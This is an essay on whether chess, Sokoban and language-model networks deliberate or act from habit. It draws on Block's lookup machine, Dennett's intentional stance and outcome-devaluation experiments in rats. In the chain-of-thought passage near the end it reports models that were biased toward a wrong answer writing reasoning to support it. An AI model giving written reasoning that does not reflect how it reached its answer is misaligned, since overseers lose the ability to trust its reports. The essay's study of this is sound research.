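Ryle judged the chess-playing boys by what they did on the board. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent, and described a machine to show why.

In Ned Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It has a sensible reply to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers.

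In a second version of the machine, the conversations form a tree, and the machine follows its branches without predicting or scoring anything. Using a tree is therefore not enough to show that a system searches the way AlphaZero does.

One objection is that the argument would apply to every machine, since people build them all. Block answers that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people have their own even though their parents helped to form it. A joke from the lookup machine is different, because one of the programmers thought of that joke. Block compares the lookup machine to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and appears brilliant, but contributes nothing because he only copies each one's moves against the other.

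A second objection is that nobody could build the machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and a conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

This is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. His opponents could add that an intelligent system must avoid such an explosion in size, but they would then be accepting his point that intelligence depends on a system's internal workings.

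The size objection is a good one for real networks. The ChessBench transformer has 270 million parameters, which hold about 8.6 billion bits at 32 bits each. Each of its 15.3 billion training labels is one of 128 ranges and takes 7 bits, so a plain list of the labels would fill about 107 billion bits, even without the positions. The network has room for about a twelfth of that list, and it also solved puzzles that were not in its training data. It must have learned regularities that carry over from one position to another, so it isn't Block's machine.

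Those regularities could still be shallow cues, or they could amount to following a line of play. Block's argument doesn't help to tell which, and he admits that he can't say what sort of "richness" a system's processing must have for the system to be intelligent. He does say that if Martians behaved as people do but processed information very differently, it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. A network could therefore deliberate without resembling either a tree search or a brain.

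### Attribution as prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a different approach, which he called the *intentional stance*. On his view, people are justified in attributing beliefs and aims to a system if doing so predicts its behaviour well. Someone playing against a chess program can't use its parameters to guess its next move, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen, because it "wants" to win and "sees" that the queen is free.

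Block's machine is the obvious counterexample. An observer could predict its replies from the beliefs and aims of the person it imitates just as well as they could predict that person's own replies. Dennett's supporters can either accept that the machine has beliefs or dismiss it as impossible.

The intentional stance has a practical advantage with trained policies, because some attributions predict the wrong move. If a network checks what each of its moves leads to, it should play any immediate checkmate. Leela's policy network once ranked another move above an immediate checkmate, until researchers removed an irrelevant pawn. The attribution "it has learned which patterns usually go with good moves" better predicts this kind of failure. The two attributions predict the same move in most positions, so an observer who judges them by their predictions has to look for positions where the predictions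 differ.

### Deliberation that took place in training

A policy might preserve deliberation that took place during training, much as a habit can preserve an earlier comparison. For example, a woman studies a map, picks the best road to work and drives it every day for years. She no longer compares roads in the morning, but she still follows the result of the comparison she once made.

How well this description fits depends on the kind of training. AlphaZero's network learned from searches guided by earlier versions of itself, so the same system did the comparing. The ChessBench transformer learned from comparisons made by Stockfish, a separate program, so it is more like Jones. It would be more accurate to say that it learned from a program that compares moves than that it deliberated in training. A network trained by behaviour cloning may copy people who deliberated or people who acted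 out of habit, and the recorded actions don't show which.

Policy-gradient training is the hardest kind to describe as deliberation, because it doesn't require predicting what the actions not taken would have led to. By the same standard, the natural selection that produced the human blink reflex would also count as deliberation.

A past comparison also can't take anything new into account. If the road closes, the woman can remember why she chose it and choose again. A policy trained on labels that left out the reasons for each choice has no such reasons to go back to. Past deliberation may explain why a policy usually chooses well, but it doesn't make the current choice depend on what its consequences would be now.

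### Rats, levers and unwanted food

While circumstances stay the same, a habit and a deliberate choice look alike. *Outcome devaluation* is a way to tell them apart in animals. A typical experiment has three stages:

1. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, they let the rat eat that food until it wants no more.
3. They put the rat back with the lever, deliver no food and count how often it presses.

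*A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* summarises the results, citing Adams and Dickinson among others. Moderately trained rats adjusted easily to the change. Overtrained rats carried on as before, and so did overtrained people in similar experiments. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour *goal-directed* and the second *habitual*. In a related test, *contingency degradation*, researchers change whether the action leads to the outcome rather than what the outcome is worth.

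The third stage must withhold the food because a rat that still got unwanted food for pressing the lever could learn from the experience to stop, and even a habit would fade. Without the food, the rat can adjust at once only by combining two things it learned separately: that the lever brings this food, and that it no longer wants it.

### A tree and a cache

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an influential model of these results. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* describes its two parts. A "tree" system learns which step leads to which and uses this to find the best sequence. A "cache" system stores only how rewarding each action is in a given situation, not what the action leads to. The tree corresponds to search with a world model, and the cache to an amortised policy or a stored value estimate.

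A simple version of the cache updates its value after each press:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

If the food is worth 1 to a hungry rat, the stored value of pressing the lever approaches 1 after long training. It is still 1 after the rat has eaten its fill, because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since. No food arrives during the test, so the value falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 after the first three presses. It would fall just as fast in a rat that was still hungry.

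The tree multiplies the chance that pressing brings food by what the food is worth now. Before the first press, this is 1 × 0 = 0 for the full rat and 1 × 1 = 1 for the hungry rat. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that still wants the food. A difference between the groups from the start suggests a tree, whereas a cache would produce a gradual decline in both.

Daw and colleagues also explained why long training produces habits. They suggested that the brain uses whichever system's estimates are more certain at the time. The tree works well with little experience, but its long calculations introduce errors that more training doesn't remove. The cache learns slowly but keeps improving. If the tree's typical error stayed at 0.2 and the cache's was 1/√n after n presses, the cache would become more reliable after 25 presses.

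*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes a later account in which planning takes control when the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of speed and the use of limited mental resources. Developers face a similar trade-off when they decide whether to run a search or train a network to replace it. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe goal-directed and habitual choice as two ends of what is probably a spectrum. AI systems that combine search with learned networks also fall between the extremes.

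### How the test can mislead

Researchers could run the same test on an AI system by changing the value of an outcome, keeping the parameters fixed, and observing the next decision. But the test can give a false positive or a false negative.

A system may pass a devaluation test without planning if it takes the goal as an input. Suppose the left lever gives sugar and the right lever gives nuts, and an agent's input includes the current value of each food. These values vary during training, but each lever always gives the same food. A network can learn the rule "press left if sugar has the higher value". It will then pass every devaluation test immediately, although it never has to predict what a lever does.

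Researchers can expose this rule by swapping the foods and letting the agent observe what each lever now delivers. A planner that updates its world model will change levers, while the network will keep pressing left for sugar. Contingency degradation can therefore reveal such a rule when a devaluation test does not. A network trained on many arrangements of levers and foods might pass both tests, and researchers would then have to examine its internals to find out how.

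This problem is especially serious for language models, because they normally receive a new goal as text in the prompt. If a model changes its answer after reading that a reward is now a penalty, it may have worked out the consequences, or it may have learned how people respond to such sentences.

A planner can also fail the test. The search at the junction evaluated an option and acted on the result, but it behaved exactly as a habit would because it stopped one step too early and relied on an out-of-date value.

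Animal researchers have faced a similar difficulty. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, damage to certain parts of the brain made animals less sensitive to both kinds of change, which seemed to show that they had fallen back on habit. But the paper acknowledges that the animals may instead have become worse at retrieving what they had learned or at turning it into action, so researchers need positive evidence that habit took over. Similarly, a network's failure on the test doesn't by itself show that it relied on a stored answer.

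The Sokoban agent needed extra steps of computation to avoid blocking a long corridor, so it might fail a test at normal speed and pass after a pause. Because a stored answer wouldn't improve with waiting, running the test both ways could distinguish slow planning from habit, provided the network has a memory that it can update during the pause.

For some networks the test gives no information. If a network's only input is a chess position, there is no way to include the new rule that checkmate loses the game, so the network will play the same moves whether or not it deliberates.

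Combining the behavioural test with internal evidence avoids some of these problems. *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain* did this with people. Activity in a region of the left prefrontal cortex carried information about the expected outcome, and this information predicted how well people adjusted when an outcome lost its value. Like the result of a successful probe, this finding is a correlation. In an artificial network, researchers could test whether the link is causal by removing the information about the outcome and checking whether the adjustment disappears.

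### Six systems compared

The table applies the three senses of "considering" and the devaluation test to systems ranging from Block's machine to a tree search. "Missing" means that the experiments covered so far don't answer the question.

| System | Represents options | Evaluates consequences | Choice depends on the evaluation | When an outcome changes value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's lookup table | Yes, as stored replies | No | No | Adjusts only if the table has an entry for the change |
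| Chess policy network | Yes, including some later moves | Missing: no clear comparison of lines | Missing: depends on later moves, perhaps only as cues | No information: it can't receive a new goal |
| Sokoban agent | Yes, as competing routes | Partly: detects blocked routes but doesn't compare lengths | Yes, for blocked routes | Missing: researchers changed walls, not rewards |
| Language model, one forward pass | Sometimes, such as a planned rhyme | Missing | Missing: a planned word can affect earlier words | Can adjust, but perhaps only by following the prompt |
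| Chain of thought | Yes, if the model writes them down | Often in words, which may be wrong or incomplete | Varies: the text may follow from the answer | Can adjust, but the text may not be the cause |
| Tree search | Yes, in its record | Yes, mostly with estimates | Yes, by a known rule | Adjusts if its model and value estimates are up to date |

The Sokoban agent comes closest to deliberation among the networks that run without an external search or written reasoning. Researchers intervened on its activations and found that its choice of route depends on signals from the walls. Adding or removing a wall resembles contingency degradation because it changes where a push can lead. The agent usually changed its plan in response. To test devaluation, researchers would have to make one target worth less than another and show the agent which one, but the version in these studies had no input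 for this information.

The most relevant experiment on whether a language model deliberates within a single forward pass steered Claude Opus 4.6 from "reward" towards "penalty". The model's choices shifted as expected if it had compared the two outcomes, but the steering may have worked like an added instruction, so evidence that the model evaluated the outcomes is still missing.

Chains of thought are the hardest to classify, because the text can contain a full comparison that had no effect on the choice. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) asks whether such text leads logically to the answer or only changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. It can do both. For example, a written running count changes the probability of the next token because it contains the number that the next step needs. In other cases the doubt is justified.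 Maar and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning to support it. They treat this as planning within the activations, where the model already holds the answer and the reasoning leads up to it, which would make the written comparison a product of the choice.

Some of the missing evidence for chess looks obtainable. Researchers could train a policy network with an extra input for the value of a draw, which in tournaments depends on what a player needs from the game. During training, they would vary this value in most kinds of position but hold it fixed in one kind, such as rook endings. They would then vary it in rook endings where one move leads to a certain draw and another to a risky attempt to win. If the network switched moves, they could patch the activations that represent the drawing line. If the patch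 removed the draw value's effect on the choice of move, that would be evidence that the network evaluates the drawing line by its outcome. A similar test on the winning attempt could show whether the network compares the two.
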